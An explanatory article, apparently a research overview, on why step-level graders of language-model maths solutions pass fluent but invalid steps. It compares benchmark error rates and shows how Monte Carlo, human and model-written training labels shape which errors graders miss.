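# Why step-level graders reward fluent but wrong reasoning, and how to detect it

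## What does a step-level grader do, and what is a false positive?

A step-level grader is a person or model that judges each step of a solution, either alongside the final answer or instead of it. Teachers have long marked mathematics this way. AI developers now build automated graders to judge which steps to trust in the solutions that language models write out. They use the scores to choose among several answers from a model, or to train the model on the reasoning that scored best. The model being graded is called the policy. A false positive is a wrong step that the grader marks as correct.

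Checking only the final answer takes less work than checking each step, but a right answer can come from wrong reasoning. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) pointed out that solutions with a wrong final answer are easy to filter out, while faulty solutions with a right one are much harder to catch. In *ProcessBench*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) measured how common these faulty solutions are by having experts with doctoral-level knowledge of mathematics find the earliest error in each of 3,400 model-written solutions. Among solutions with a correct final answer, 3.5% contained a wrong step on grade-school problems and 18.8% on the harder MATH problems. On two sets of Olympiad-level problems, the shares were 32.2% and 51.8%. These exact shares apply only to the open models of 2024 that wrote the solutions, but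 the problem persists. *Unmasking Reasoning Processes*, a 2026 benchmark, found that 66 of 996 correct answers scored 3 or less for the quality of their reasoning.

Many problems also have no short answer to check. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) collects model solutions to recent Olympiad problems, and 78.5% of its cases are open-ended, mostly proofs. A proof is valid only if every step is, so the grader has to check each one.

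### A worked example

Suppose the task is to solve √(x + 2) = x, and the solution runs:

1. Square both sides: x + 2 = x².
2. Rearrange: x² − x − 2 = 0.
3. Factor: (x − 2)(x + 1) = 0.
4. So x = 2 or x = −1.
5. Both x = 2 and x = −1 are solutions of the equation.

The algebra is right, but line 5 is wrong. When x = −1, the left side of the original equation is √1, which is 1, and the right side is −1. Squaring both sides keeps every solution of the original equation, but it can add false ones because different numbers, such as 1 and −1, can have the same square. Lines 1 to 4 therefore prove only that any solution must be 2 or −1, and the solver still has to check each candidate in the original equation.

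Checking the final answer would catch this, since the only correct answer is 2. But if the question had asked for the largest solution, the same five lines would have given 2, and the check would have passed them.

### Steps, prefixes and the first error

A step is usually a line or a short paragraph, but there is no natural unit. Some models break lines often and others rarely, so Zheng and colleagues had a language model re-divide the solutions into steps of comparable size before the experts saw them. A prefix is the problem together with all the steps up to some point. Graders need the prefix because whether a step is correct depends on what came before it.

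Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, count a step as erroneous if its conclusion is false or does not follow from what comes before it. The first error in the example is line 5, since everything above it is true and follows. Uesato and colleagues told their annotators that a major mistake is a step that states something incorrect, or one that the solver would have to undo to reach the right solution. This definition picks out the same line, since the solver does not have to undo the squaring. The *ProcessBench* guidelines also count missing conditions as errors, so an annotator might fault line 1 for leaving out that x cannot be negative.

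An error can also show up later than the step that introduced it. If line 1 had read "this is equivalent to x + 2 = x²", the mistake would have been in line 1 but become apparent only at line 5. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* that this is a general weakness of checking forwards, one step at a time, because an early mistake can look fine when the grader reaches it, and the first step the grader rejects may only be a consequence of that mistake.

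Steps after the first error are harder still to label. Say the solution continues with a sixth line, "The solutions add up to 1." The addition is right and its premise is false. Researchers have dealt with such lines in at least four ways:

- **Leave them out.** Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, an OpenAI study built on about 800,000 human step labels, stopped labelling at the first wrong step. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) likewise discards everything after it.
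- **Count them as wrong.** Uesato and colleagues marked every step from the first major mistake onwards as incorrect. Pandit and colleagues fail any step derived from an earlier mistake, and expressly refuse the school practice of "error carried forward", which credits sound work on a wrong earlier result.
- **Give them a category of their own.** *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math reasoning with LLMs* (2025) has the term "accumulation error" for a step that is valid in itself and rests on a false premise.
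- **Look at what the step does with the error.** In *AudioProcessBench* (2026), a benchmark of reasoning about sound recordings, a later step that merely restates the position can count as correct, while a step that uses the earlier error to get further is wrong.

The choice affects any error rate that researchers report. If a grader passes line 6 because 2 + (−1) is 1, that counts as a false positive under the rules of *Hard2Verify*, but not as an error in a dataset that stops at line 5.

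### Three kinds of automated grader

A process reward model, or PRM, is a model trained to give each reasoning step a score. In its plainest form it reads the solution once and puts out a number after every step. Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Process Reward Models*, call this type discriminative and write the score as

r_t = σ(f(x, s₁, …, s_t)),

where x is the problem, s₁ to s_t are the steps so far, f is the raw output of the network and σ squeezes it into the range from 0 to 1. The training labels come from people, from another language model, or from an automatic estimate of how often solutions continued from that step reach the right answer. In principle the number concerns the present step only. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, distinguish a PRM in this respect from a value model,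 which predicts whether the solution will come out right in the end.

A generative PRM writes out a check of the step before giving its verdict. The score is often the probability of "yes" against "no" after the check. On line 5, the check might include substituting −1 back into the equation, which a grader that outputs only a number can't write out. *ScalePRM* (2025) trains both a version that gives only a verdict on each step and a version that writes a rationale before each verdict.

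A critic model is a general language model prompted to check a solution and report where it goes wrong, with no special training as a grader. *ProcessBench* asked critic models for the number of the first wrong paragraph, or −1 if there was none. *Hard2Verify* also asked for a yes or no on every step.

To compare PRMs with critics, researchers have to turn PRM scores into verdicts by choosing a threshold. When Lightman and colleagues used their large PRM to label data for smaller ones, they counted a step as incorrect if the model gave the "negative" label a probability above 20%. They chose this low threshold because the model slightly favoured approval. A stricter threshold rejects more wrong steps but also more correct ones, so a PRM's error rate depends on the threshold as well as the model.

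The scores have three main uses. In best-of-N, a developer samples N solutions to a problem and keeps the one with the highest score; Lightman and colleagues sampled up to 1,860 solutions per problem. In guided search, the developer uses the scores to choose steps before the solution is complete. Uesato and colleagues generated 96 candidates for the next step, kept the one their PRM scored highest, and repeated the process from there. The third use is reinforcement learning, which they did by training the policy on the solutions this search produced.

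### From step scores to a solution score

Best-of-N needs one number per solution. Lightman and colleagues multiplied the step scores, which gives the probability that every step is correct if one reads each score as a probability. The minimum treats a solution as being as good as its worst step. *VersaPRM* (2025) also sets out two other rules, the score of the last step and the average. Suppose a PRM gives lines 1 to 4 of the example 0.98, 0.97, 0.99 and 0.96 (invented figures), and either catches line 5 or passes it:

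| Rule | Line 5 scores 0.10 | Line 5 scores 0.90 |
|---|---|---|
| Product | 0.09 | 0.81 |
| Minimum | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| Last step | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| Average | 0.80 | 0.96 |

Averaging offsets the one bad step with the good ones, so the solution still scores fairly well. The last-step rule works here only because the error is in the last step; an error in the middle lowers the score only if the grader marks down what follows. The product has a milder fault, which is that it slightly penalizes long solutions. Five steps at 0.98 each give 0.90, and twenty give 0.67. The product and minimum performed similarly in the OpenAI study, where best-of-1,860 selection solved 78.2% of the test problems with the product and 77.6% with the minimum. None of the rules helps in the right-hand column, where the grader missed the error.

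### The error rates

Each step is right or wrong, and the grader passes it or rejects it:

| | Grader passes it | Grader rejects it |
|---|---|---|
| **Step is right** | true positive | false negative |
| **Step is wrong** | false positive | true negative |

Four rates follow from the table.

- The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of right steps that the grader passes.
- The true-negative rate (TNR) is the share of wrong steps that it rejects.
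- The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of wrong steps that it passes, so FPR = 1 − TNR.
- Precision is the share of passed steps that are in fact right.

"Positive" here means "correct", as it does in *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026). Other papers reverse the terms. Jia and colleagues label an error 1 and call it the positive case, so a false positive in their sense would be a sound step that the grader flags. Anyone comparing rates across papers first has to check which definition each paper uses.

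Precision depends on the share of steps that are correct, while FPR does not. *Hard2Verify* contains 1,080 right steps and 780 wrong ones. A hypothetical grader with a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 50% would pass 972 of the right steps and 390 of the wrong ones, for a precision of 71%. In the data that Lightman and colleagues collected, 73.1% of the steps are correct, so the same grader would reach 83% precision there without being any better at spotting errors. Plain accuracy is misleading in a similar way. A grader that passed every step in *Hard2Verify* would be 58% accurate without finding any mistakes. *ProcessBench* and *Hard2Verify* therefore report the harmonic mean of the accuracy on right cases and the accuracy on wrong ones, which is zero for such a grader. They call it F1, though in most other fields F1 combines precision with the true-positive rate.

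Results also depend on whether one counts steps or whole solutions. Under the strict rule, a solution is wrong if any step is wrong, so the share of correct solutions can be much lower than the share of correct steps. In *Hard2Verify*, more than half of Claude Sonnet 4's steps were right, but only 4 of its 72 solutions were right throughout. Counting solutions can also hide a grader's mistakes. If the grader rejects line 2 of the example, which is correct, and passes line 5, which is wrong, it has misjudged two steps, but its verdict that the solution is wrong is still correct.

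### Fluency, plausibility and validity

Line 5 can be written in many ways. Here are two versions that make the same false claim, followed by two other endings for comparison:

| Last step | Fluent? | Plausible? | Valid? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Hence the equation has exactly two solutions, x = 2 and x = −1." | yes | yes | no |
| "So, um, both of those work I think? 2 and −1, they're both solutions." | no | yes | no |
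| "Hence the equation has exactly two solutions, x = 2 and x = 7." | yes | no | no |
| "−1 no good, root gives 1 there not −1. 2 ok, root of 4 is 2. just 2 then." | no | yes | yes |

Fluency is how easily and naturally a text reads, whether or not it is true. A step is plausible if its content is something a competent solver might well write at that point, and a plausible error is a wrong step of that kind. A step is valid if it follows from what came before, so a true statement can still be invalid. For example, "The only solution is 2", written straight after line 4 with no check, is true but unsupported, and Pandit and colleagues would give it no credit.

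A plausible error can have no verbal warning signs. In one problem from the OpenAI study, Alice and Bob each have a bag with one ball in each of five colours. Alice moves a random ball to Bob's bag, Bob moves a random ball back, and the question is how likely the bags are to end up with the same contents. The PRM passed a step that gave five ways to exchange the same colour, one for each colour. But Bob has two balls of that colour after Alice's move and can return either, so there are ten ways out of thirty. The correct answer is 1/3, but the solution gave 1/6.

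For a language model, fluency corresponds roughly to how probable the text is. A common measure is surprisal, the average of −log p over the tokens (words or pieces of words), where p is the probability the model gives each token at its position. Low surprisal means the text is probable, but *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) warns that it does not establish correctness. Surprisal also doesn't isolate fluency, because it depends on content. For example, "x = 7" can be an improbable ending to a sentence that reads smoothly.

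Agrawal and colleagues attribute false positives to fluency and local plausibility together, and the table suggests a way to test which one a grader responds to. A grader that responds to fluency will score the confident version of line 5 above the hesitant one, although the mathematics is identical. If it responds to local plausibility instead, it will pass both versions and reject the line with the 7.

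## How often do graders pass wrong steps, and which errors get through?

Researchers measure how many wrong steps a grader passes by running it on solutions whose errors people have already located. Most comparisons start from *ProcessBench*, a set of 3,400 marked solutions that Zheng and colleagues published in 2024. Twelve open models wrote the solutions to problems from GSM8K (grade school), MATH (competitions), and OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH (mostly Olympiads). Three experts marked each solution with the help of a reference solution. If they disagreed, the team brought in up to two more. It discarded the solutions on which no three experts agreed, about 30% of the total, so the test probably has fewer debatable errors than models really make. Even so, the first three experts had all agreed on only 47.8% of the wrong Omni-MATH solutions that were kept.

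On a wrong solution, a grader gets credit only for identifying the exact step where the first error occurs. The F1 score balances its accuracy on these solutions against its accuracy on correct ones.

PRMs did worse on this test than the better critic models. The five public PRMs averaged between 26.6 and 42.1 over the four sets, while GPT-4o averaged 61.9, the open reasoning model QwQ-32B-Preview 71.5, and o1-mini, a small OpenAI reasoning model, 87.9. A PRM that Zheng and colleagues trained on OpenAI's human step labels averaged 56.5, between the public PRMs and GPT-4o. Llama-3.1-8B, a weaker critic, averaged 5.1, below every PRM.

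A grader can have a low F1 because it passes errors or because it rejects correct work. On Omni-MATH, Llama-3.1-8B rejected more than 99% of the correct solutions. Llama-3.3-70B had the opposite problem, accepting 90.5% of the correct solutions but locating only 28.2% of the first errors. The remaining 71.8% is not a false-positive rate, because it also includes cases where the grader rejected a sound step before the error.

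### Newer models and harder tests

The gap between PRMs and critics on *ProcessBench* has since narrowed. *LSR-Ben* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists 78.3 for Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B and 77.8 for the much smaller Universal-PRM-7B. Without extended reasoning, GPT-5.5 scored 72.7 and Gemini-3.8-flash 83.4; with it, they scored 80.1 and 84.4. The 2024 scores for GPT-4o, QwQ and the public PRMs are therefore out of date. The 87.9 for o1-mini is still higher than any of these newer results, but the two teams ran their tests separately, so small differences between their scores may mean little.

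The PRMs do much worse outside mathematics. *LSR-Ben* applies the same task and scoring rule to 3,595 solutions in four sciences and five kinds of logical reasoning. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B's average F1 falls to 37.4, while Gemini-3.8-flash scores 64.4 with extended reasoning and GPT-5.5 scores 58.9. VersaPRM, which was also trained on other subjects, scores 34.1 with about a ninth as many parameters as the 72B model.

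Sun and colleagues also distinguish two ways a grader can fail on a wrong solution. It can reject a sound step before the first error, or it can reach the first error and pass it. The second failure is a false positive, though they reverse the terms and call it a false negative. The last column below divides the rate of this second failure by the share of solutions in which the grader reached the error. The critics ran without extended reasoning.

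| Grader | Rejects a step too early | Passes the first error | Passes it, if it gets that far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 16.6% | 56.7% | 68% |
| VersaPRM | 19.6% | 54.4% | 68% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 26.0% | 28.0% | 38% |
| Gemini-3.8-flash | 24.3% | 24.4% | 32% |
| GPT-5.5 | 41.7% | 18.1% | 31% |

GPT-5.5 seems to miss fewer errors than Gemini-3.8-flash, but much of the difference comes from GPT-5.5 stopping before it reaches the error. When both graders reach the error, they pass it about equally often.

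Scores also fall on harder mathematics. On *Hard2Verify*, a collection of frontier-model solutions to recent Olympiad problems, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B scored 37.3 for finding the first error, down from 78.3 on *ProcessBench*. Llama-3.3-70B fell from 58.0 to 2.5. GPT-5 scored highest of the 29 graders, at 69.7.

Pandit and colleagues also had the graders judge every step. They report the mean m of each grader's true-positive and true-negative rates, and the harmonic mean h. Since the two rates add up to 2m and multiply to mh, one can recover them both:

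m ± √(m² − mh).

For GPT-5, m is 86.5 and h is 85.8, which gives rates of 94% and 79%. The graders in this test lean towards approval, so the higher rate is the one for right steps, and GPT-5 passes about 21% of wrong steps. The share of wrong steps passed is about 21% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 56% for Claude Sonnet 4, 86% for GPT-4.1 and 90% for Llama-3.3-70B. The weaker graders come closer to accepting every step, right or wrong. These figures date from October 2025, and the best graders today probably do better because stronger models have come out since.

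### How a good score can go with a high false-positive rate

*PRMBench* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2025) labels every step, including those after the first error, which *ProcessBench* leaves unlabelled. It has 83,456 step labels across 6,216 samples. Most of the samples are correct solutions from OpenAI's human-labelled data that GPT-4o rewrote to include a particular type of error. Five volunteers checked a tenth of the samples and approved over 92% of the changes as correct and reasonable. The errors are therefore mostly genuine, but GPT-4o inserted them deliberately, and they may differ from mistakes that occur naturally.

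The main score, PRMScore, is the unweighted average of two F1 scores, one for right steps and one for wrong steps. Both depend on precision, unlike the F1 of *ProcessBench*. In early 2025 the best models, o1-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, both scored 68.8, against 83.8 for three human volunteers and 50 for guessing. Newer models have long since replaced those two, so the 15-point gap is out of date.

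Agrawal and colleagues set the underlying rates for five graders beside their PRMScores in June 2026.

| Grader | Right steps passed (TPR) | Wrong steps rejected (TNR) | Wrong steps passed (FPR) | PRMScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-PRM-7B | 95.36% | 30.66% | 69.34% | 65.5 |
| ReasonEval-7B | 95.5% | 21.2% | 78.8% | 60.0 |
| ThinkPRM-7B | 83.29% | 50.89% | 49.11% | 64.3 |
| GenPRM-7B | 52.25% | 73.92% | 26.08% | 50.5 |
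| GPT-4o | 82.9% | 58.2% | 41.8% | 66.8 |

Qwen-PRM-7B has the second-best PRMScore here but passes more than two thirds of the wrong steps. GenPRM-7B passes the fewest wrong steps, but it rejects almost half of the right ones and its PRMScore is no better than guessing. *Hard2Verify* scores graders by the harmonic mean of the share of right steps they accept and the share of wrong steps they reject, which would put GenPRM-7B (61) ahead of Qwen-PRM-7B (46).

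A grader can miss most errors and still have high precision and accuracy, because most steps are right. Suppose that 860 of 1,000 steps are right and 140 are wrong, which is close to the proportions in *PRMBench*. Qwen-PRM-7B would pass about 820 of the right steps and 97 of the wrong ones, giving it a precision of 89% (820 out of 917) and an accuracy of 86%. A grader that passed every step would score 86% on both measures, so Qwen-PRM-7B's error detection adds only about three points of precision.

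GenPRM-7B would pass about 449 right steps and 37 wrong ones, for a precision of 92%. That is only three points above Qwen-PRM-7B, although GenPRM-7B would pass fewer than half as many wrong steps. It would also reject 411 right steps, compared with 40 for Qwen-PRM-7B. Precision alone doesn't show these differences, which matter when choosing between the two. Agrawal and colleagues reduced the false-positive rate from 69.3% to 47.1% with a different training method, PRISM.

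The 69% includes redundant steps, which Song and colleagues count as wrong. A step that repeats an earlier calculation isn't false, and Qwen-PRM-7B passes nearly all such steps. If we exclude them and weight its pass rate for each remaining error type by the number of wrong steps of that type, it passes about 66% of the wrong steps, so redundancy explains very little of the problem.

### Which errors get through

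*PRMBench* has eight categories of planted errors. The table gives an example from each, with the share of wrong steps that a PRM and a critic model pass. The last column gives the human volunteers' PRMScore.

| Type of error | Example | Qwen-PRM-7B passes | GPT-4o passes | Human score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redundancy | Works out 1.50 ÷ 1,200 a second time | 97% | 30% | 80.2 |
| Circular logic | Assumes that x³ − 2x + 1 = 2, then "confirms" it | 84% | 34% | 81.7 |
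| False premise | Adds a 10% transaction fee that the problem never mentions | 57% | 45% | 84.8 |
| Contradiction | Substitutes x² = x − 1 after deriving x² = x + 1 | 62% | 26% | 85.0 |
| Rule from elsewhere | Replaces x³ with the cube root of x | 61% | 20% | 81.3 |
| Confident error | "Corrects" a right result of 1,250 to 12,500 | 40% | 44% | 86.1 |
| Missing condition | Treats (√(x − 3))² = 5 as \|x − 3\| = 5 | 82% | 65% | 81.6 |
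| Trap | Applies the mean value theorem to a vector-valued function | 63% | 61% | 82.1 |

A ninth category contains no errors. It tests whether a grader accepts different correct solutions to the same problem, such as two ways of finding the price of a pencil. Most graders do very well on it, as one would expect of graders that approve almost everything.

Apart from redundancy, the PRM most often passes circular logic and missing conditions. GPT-4o most often passes missing conditions and traps. Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking is similar, passing 72% of the missing conditions and 63% of the traps, but only 23% of the steps that use a rule from elsewhere.

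The example of a missing condition closely resembles the √(x + 2) = x problem. Replacing the left side with |x − 3| gives the solutions 8 and −2, but √(x − 3) isn't a real number when x is −2, so only 8 works. The algebra after the replacement is correct, but it omits the requirement that x be at least 3. The trap is harder to spot. It involves the mean value theorem, by which a smooth function's average rate of change over an interval equals its exact rate of change at some point inside. For a function with three components, this holds for each component separately, but usually at three different points. The rewritten solution treats them as one point, and nothing in its wording reveals the error.

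Pandit and colleagues found the same kind of miss in errors that models made on their own. They reviewed verdicts from Seed-OSS-36B, a fairly strong open critic, and found that it repeatedly accepted claims with only partial support. It passed a step where Gemini 2.5 Pro showed that two expressions were equal at a single point and then treated them as equal everywhere. It also passed a step where Claude Sonnet 4 split a proof into cases and left one out.

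Different errors get through outside mathematics. On *LSR-Ben*, the four best PRMs most often passed false statements of background knowledge, missing them in 67% of the solutions whose first error was of that kind, compared with 51% for logical errors. The four best critics most often passed miscalculations, at 36%, and averaged 29% on knowledge errors. GPT-5.5 without extended reasoning is an extreme case, passing 43% of miscalculations but only 11% to 17% of factual, knowledge and logical errors.

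### Are these the plausible errors or the hard ones?

A grader might pass a wrong step because it looks right, or because checking it takes more mathematics than the grader can do. If difficulty were the only reason, people should struggle with the same errors, and to some extent they do. Across the seven error types other than redundancy, the rank correlation between the volunteers' scores and the grader's is 0.75 for Qwen-PRM-7B and 0.46 for GPT-4o, where 1 would mean the same order.

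But the human scores for the seven types lie within five points of each other, while the graders' rates vary far more. The volunteers scored 81.6 on missing conditions and 81.3 on rules from elsewhere, yet GPT-4o passes 65% of the first type and 20% of the second. Replacing x³ with a cube root looks odd, while a missing condition leaves only ordinary-looking algebra. This comparison favours plausibility as the explanation, though the human data are limited. Song and colleagues gave the volunteers 50 samples of each type, and each volunteer marked only three types, so differences between volunteers may explain some of the differences between types.

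GPT-5.5 missed arithmetic errors more than any other kind, even though redoing a multiplication is much easier than judging a proof. This is further evidence that difficulty doesn't fully explain which errors get through. A wrong number looks much like a right one until someone redoes the calculation, and the model had little room to do that with extended reasoning turned off.

Graders also miss more errors on harder problems. As a critic on *ProcessBench*, Qwen2.5-72B located the first error in 62.8% of wrong solutions to grade-school problems, 46.3% on MATH, 38.7% on OlympiadBench and 36.6% on Omni-MATH. Across the same four sets, the share of right solutions it accepted fell only from 96.9% to 90.9%. It mostly kept approving solutions to harder problems rather than guessing, which would have led it to reject many right ones too. The weaker graders on *Hard2Verify* behave the same way,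 and Pandit and colleagues note that a grader's rank on that benchmark roughly follows its ability to solve hard problems.

Difficulty affects whether a grader can find a flaw, and many graders approve a step when they find none. Plausible errors are therefore the most likely to pass, because the grader has to do the mathematics to notice them. More reasoning helps. On *Hard2Verify*, the open model gpt-oss-120B's F1 for judging steps rose from 61.5 at its lowest reasoning setting to 74.6 at its highest. A majority vote over up to 16 quick verdicts from the smaller gpt-oss-20B made almost no difference, which suggests that its quick checks miss largely the same errors each time.

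Confidence is a partial exception. Qwen-PRM-7B passes confident errors less often than any other type, so an assured tone is not enough to get a wrong step approved. Tone may still have an effect. The confident step in the example contradicts a correct result a few lines earlier, and *PRMBench* has no hesitant version of the same mistake for comparison. Separating tone from content requires matched pairs, such as edited versions of *ProcessBench* solutions.

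## How do training labels teach a grader to pass plausible errors?

A PRM learns from steps labeled right or wrong. If steps with a certain kind of error are labeled correct, the PRM learns to pass that error. Monte Carlo estimation labels a step automatically, based on the answers reached by solutions continued from that step. Zhang and colleagues trained the same 7-billion-parameter model on Monte Carlo labels, labels from another language model, and human labels.

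| Source of labels | Samples | First errors located, Omni-MATH | Right solutions accepted, Omni-MATH | Average F1, *ProcessBench* | Best-of-8 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo (Math-Shepherd data) | 440,000 | 4.0% | 95.0% | 28.9 | 64.3% |
| Monte Carlo (their own data) | 860,000 | 12.1% | 54.4% | 40.1 | 65.9% |
| Qwen2.5-72B, a language model | 860,000 | 22.3% | 95.4% | 46.5 | 65.3% |
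| People (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 29.8% | 86.3% | 56.5 | 64.9% |

The two sets of 860,000 contain the same solutions, so only the labels differ. The grader trained on human labels found errors best, with the least data. Best-of-8 ranks the last three rows in the opposite order because of a flaw in best-of-8 as a test.

### Monte Carlo labels

The standard procedure comes from Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, who define the quality of a step as its potential to lead to the correct answer. To label a step, they give the problem and the solution up to that step to a language model, the completer, which finishes the solution N times. If the N final answers are a₁ to a_N and the correct answer is a*, the step can get one of two labels:

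hard label = 1 if at least one a_j equals a*, and 0 otherwise

soft label = (number of a_j equal to a*) / N

Nobody has to read the step, so the method is cheap. It is also blind to how the solution reached its answer.

Suppose the problem is to simplify 16/64, and the solution begins, "Cancel the sixes to get 1/4." This step is invalid because one can cancel common factors but not common digits. But the result is correct, since dividing both numbers by 16 also gives 1/4. The completer only has to state the result, so all eight continuations end in 1/4, and the step's hard and soft labels are both 1. On 26/64, the same trick gives 2/4, or 1/2, when the correct answer is 13/32. Continuations that accept the step now fail, and its label is 0. The reasoning is equally bad in both problems, but the labels differ because cancelling the sixes happens to give the right answer for 16/64.

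A wrong step can also get a good label because the completer ignores or repairs the mistake. If each of N continuations recovers with probability p, the chance of a hard label of 1 is 1 − (1 − p)^N. For p = 10%, that is 34% with four continuations, 57% with eight and 81% with sixteen. Wang, Li and colleagues compared hard labels with their own judgements of 160 steps from grade-school solutions. The labels were 86% accurate at N = 4 and became less accurate as N grew, which they attributed to false positives.

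Requiring more than one success would remove many of these false labels, but it would also penalize correct steps in hard problems. If each continuation from a correct step has a 30% chance of success, at least one of eight will succeed 94% of the time, but five or more will succeed only 6% of the time. Zhang and colleagues tried cutoffs from one eighth to seven eighths, and their PRMs got worse as the cutoff rose, so they kept the lenient rule. The same trade-off exists outside mathematics. *Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment and Self-Distillation* (2026), which trains a PRM for writing software tests, warns that a low cutoff may let in noisy positive labels and reports that 46 of 450 step labels were corrected by hand.

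Monte Carlo labels can make a grader too strict as well as too lenient. The PRM trained on Math-Shepherd data accepts nearly everything, while the one trained on Zhang and colleagues' Monte Carlo data rejects almost half of the correct Omni-MATH solutions and still locates few errors. Both have learned to predict success more than to check steps, and on hard problems those predictions can be too high or too low.

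### Why best-of-N hides the fault

Best-of-N counts a selection as a success if the final answer is right, so a PRM gets full credit for picking the 16/64 solution and gains nothing by marking it down for the invalid step. Zhang and colleagues therefore looked separately at the *ProcessBench* solutions that have a right answer and a wrong step. Of the 259 on Omni-MATH, the PRM trained on Math-Shepherd data caught 1.2%, and the same model trained on human labels caught 28.2%. Yet the two PRMs' best-of-8 scores differ by less than a point, and neither beat a majority vote among the eight answers.

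Developers who tune a PRM for best-of-N may end up with one that mostly checks the answer. In four of the public PRMs that Zhang and colleagues examined, more than 40% of solutions had their lowest score on the final step, which usually contains the answer. PRMs trained on Monte Carlo labels also selected better when each solution was scored by its last step alone, while those trained on human or model-written labels selected better with the product or minimum of the step scores. The Monte Carlo result is what one would expect if each step's score predicts whether the final answer will be correct, since the last prediction is based on the most information.

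The same bias affects a result that seems to favour Monte Carlo labels. Wang, Li and colleagues found that their labels outperformed PRM800K on MATH, but they measured this by selecting among up to 256 solutions and checking the final answer. They attribute the result to having four times as much data, from models closer to those under test. That may well explain why their PRM selected answers better, but it doesn't show that the PRM was better at finding errors.

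### Keeping only the labels on which two methods agree

To filter out noisy labels, Zhang and colleagues also had Qwen2.5-72B check every solution, and kept only those where it and Monte Carlo estimation put the first error in the same place. This left about 40% of the 860,000 samples. A PRM trained on these did about as well on *ProcessBench* as one trained on all of Qwen2.5-72B's labels, and far better than one trained on all the Monte Carlo labels. Hard and soft labels had performed similarly on the noisy data, but hard labels did much better on the filtered data.

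The team then filtered 3 million samples down to 1.5 million and trained the Qwen2.5-Math-PRM models on them. The 7B version scores 73.5 on *ProcessBench* and catches 56.0% of the Omni-MATH solutions that have a right answer but a wrong step. The same model, also called Qwen-PRM-7B, passes 69% of the wrong steps in *PRMBench*, so filtering leaves much of the problem unsolved.

One weakness of the filter is that the PRM's training data never includes a lucky error labelled as an error, however good the second checker is. If Qwen2.5-72B rejects the 16/64 step, the two methods disagree and the filter drops the solution. If Qwen2.5-72B misses the error, the solution stays in the data with the step labelled correct.

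### Human labels

Human labellers can reject the 16/64 step whether or not the final answer is correct. For PRM800K, the dataset that Lightman and colleagues collected, labellers marked each step as positive, negative or neutral. They knew the correct final answer but had no reference solution, so that they would not favour one route to it. To join the main phase, a labeller had to agree with the researchers on at least 75% of 30 test questions.

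That phase supplied about 95% of the labels, in ten rounds. In each round, the team sampled many solutions per problem, ranked them with its current PRM, and showed labellers the highest-scoring ones whose final answer was wrong. It then retrained the PRM on the new labels. The dataset therefore contains many errors that a PRM had already failed to catch. In a smaller experiment, where the large PRM supplied the labels instead of people, choosing solutions this way was about 2.6 times as data-efficient as choosing them at random.

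The selection also makes the data lopsided. Only 14.2% of the solutions are correct, but 73.1% of the steps are. A wrong solution usually has several right steps before its first error, and because labelling stops at that error, it adds only one wrong step to the data. Agrawal and colleagues give this explanation, but they also suggest that the imbalance is partly because correct solutions are easier to collect. That can't be the reason here, since OpenAI deliberately collected wrong ones.

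The imbalance between positive and negative labels is worse than 73 to 27. PRM800K has about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions, or nearly eleven per solution, and almost every solution has at most one negative label. Negative labels can therefore make up only about a tenth of the total, so most of the labels outside the 73.1% that are positive must be neutral.

Lightman and colleagues used the neutral label for "subtly misleading" steps as well as for valid steps that make no progress, and their best scoring rule counted neutral as correct. *Error Typing for Smarter Rewards* (Pala, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) also treats every neutral step as free of errors, though not as a good step. Some plausible errors may enter the training data this way.

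PRM800K also has few lucky errors, because the team chose solutions with wrong answers. Even so, the PRM trained on it caught far more of them than the one trained on Math-Shepherd data. Training on human judgments of the steps themselves seems to help a PRM catch even errors that are rare in the dataset.

### Labels written by models and proof checkers

When a language model labels the steps, the labels no longer depend directly on the final answer, but the PRM learns to miss the errors that the labeller misses. GPT-4o passes 65% of the missing-condition errors in *PRMBench*. If it labelled training data containing similar errors, it would mark about two thirds of them as correct steps, and a PRM that fitted those labels well would learn to approve them.

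In Zhang and colleagues' results, a 7B PRM locates fewer first errors than the model that labelled its training data. As a critic on *ProcessBench*, Qwen2.5-72B locates 62.8% of the first errors on grade-school problems and 36.6% on Omni-MATH. The PRM trained on its labels locates 44.0% and 22.3%, and accepts slightly more of the right solutions. The PRM's smaller size can't explain the whole gap, because the same 7B model locates 53.1% and 29.8% after training on human labels.

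*VersaPRM* gave its labeller, Llama-3.1-70B, the correct answer and detailed definitions of good and bad steps. Knowing the answer should expose mistakes that change it, but it doesn't help with the 16/64 step, where the mistake leaves the answer correct.

A high overall agreement rate can hide poor agreement on some types of step. *PRO-Step* (2026), a study of models that search for documents to answer questions, reports that its authors agreed with a model's labels on 84% of steps in 50 solutions. But in an audit by type of step, Cohen's kappa (where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would give) was 0.82 for answers, 0.52 for searches and only 0.12 for reasoning. Reasoning steps were a tenth of the audit, and labellers had to decide whether each added "new useful information", which is a vaguer question than whether a derivation is valid.

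Pala and colleagues added detail to human labels by asking a 32B reasoning model whether each step that people had marked wrong contained a mathematical error or an inconsistency with earlier steps. Their PRM predicts these two faults first and then scores the step. Trained on about 400,000 samples, it reached a PRMScore of 67.7, against 65.5 for Qwen-PRM-7B. When the PRM predicted the faults and the step's score together, its PRMScore fell to 64.9, so looking for specific faults first seems to help. However, they dropped the human-marked errors in which the labelling model found no fault, which are probably the most deceptive errors in the dataset.

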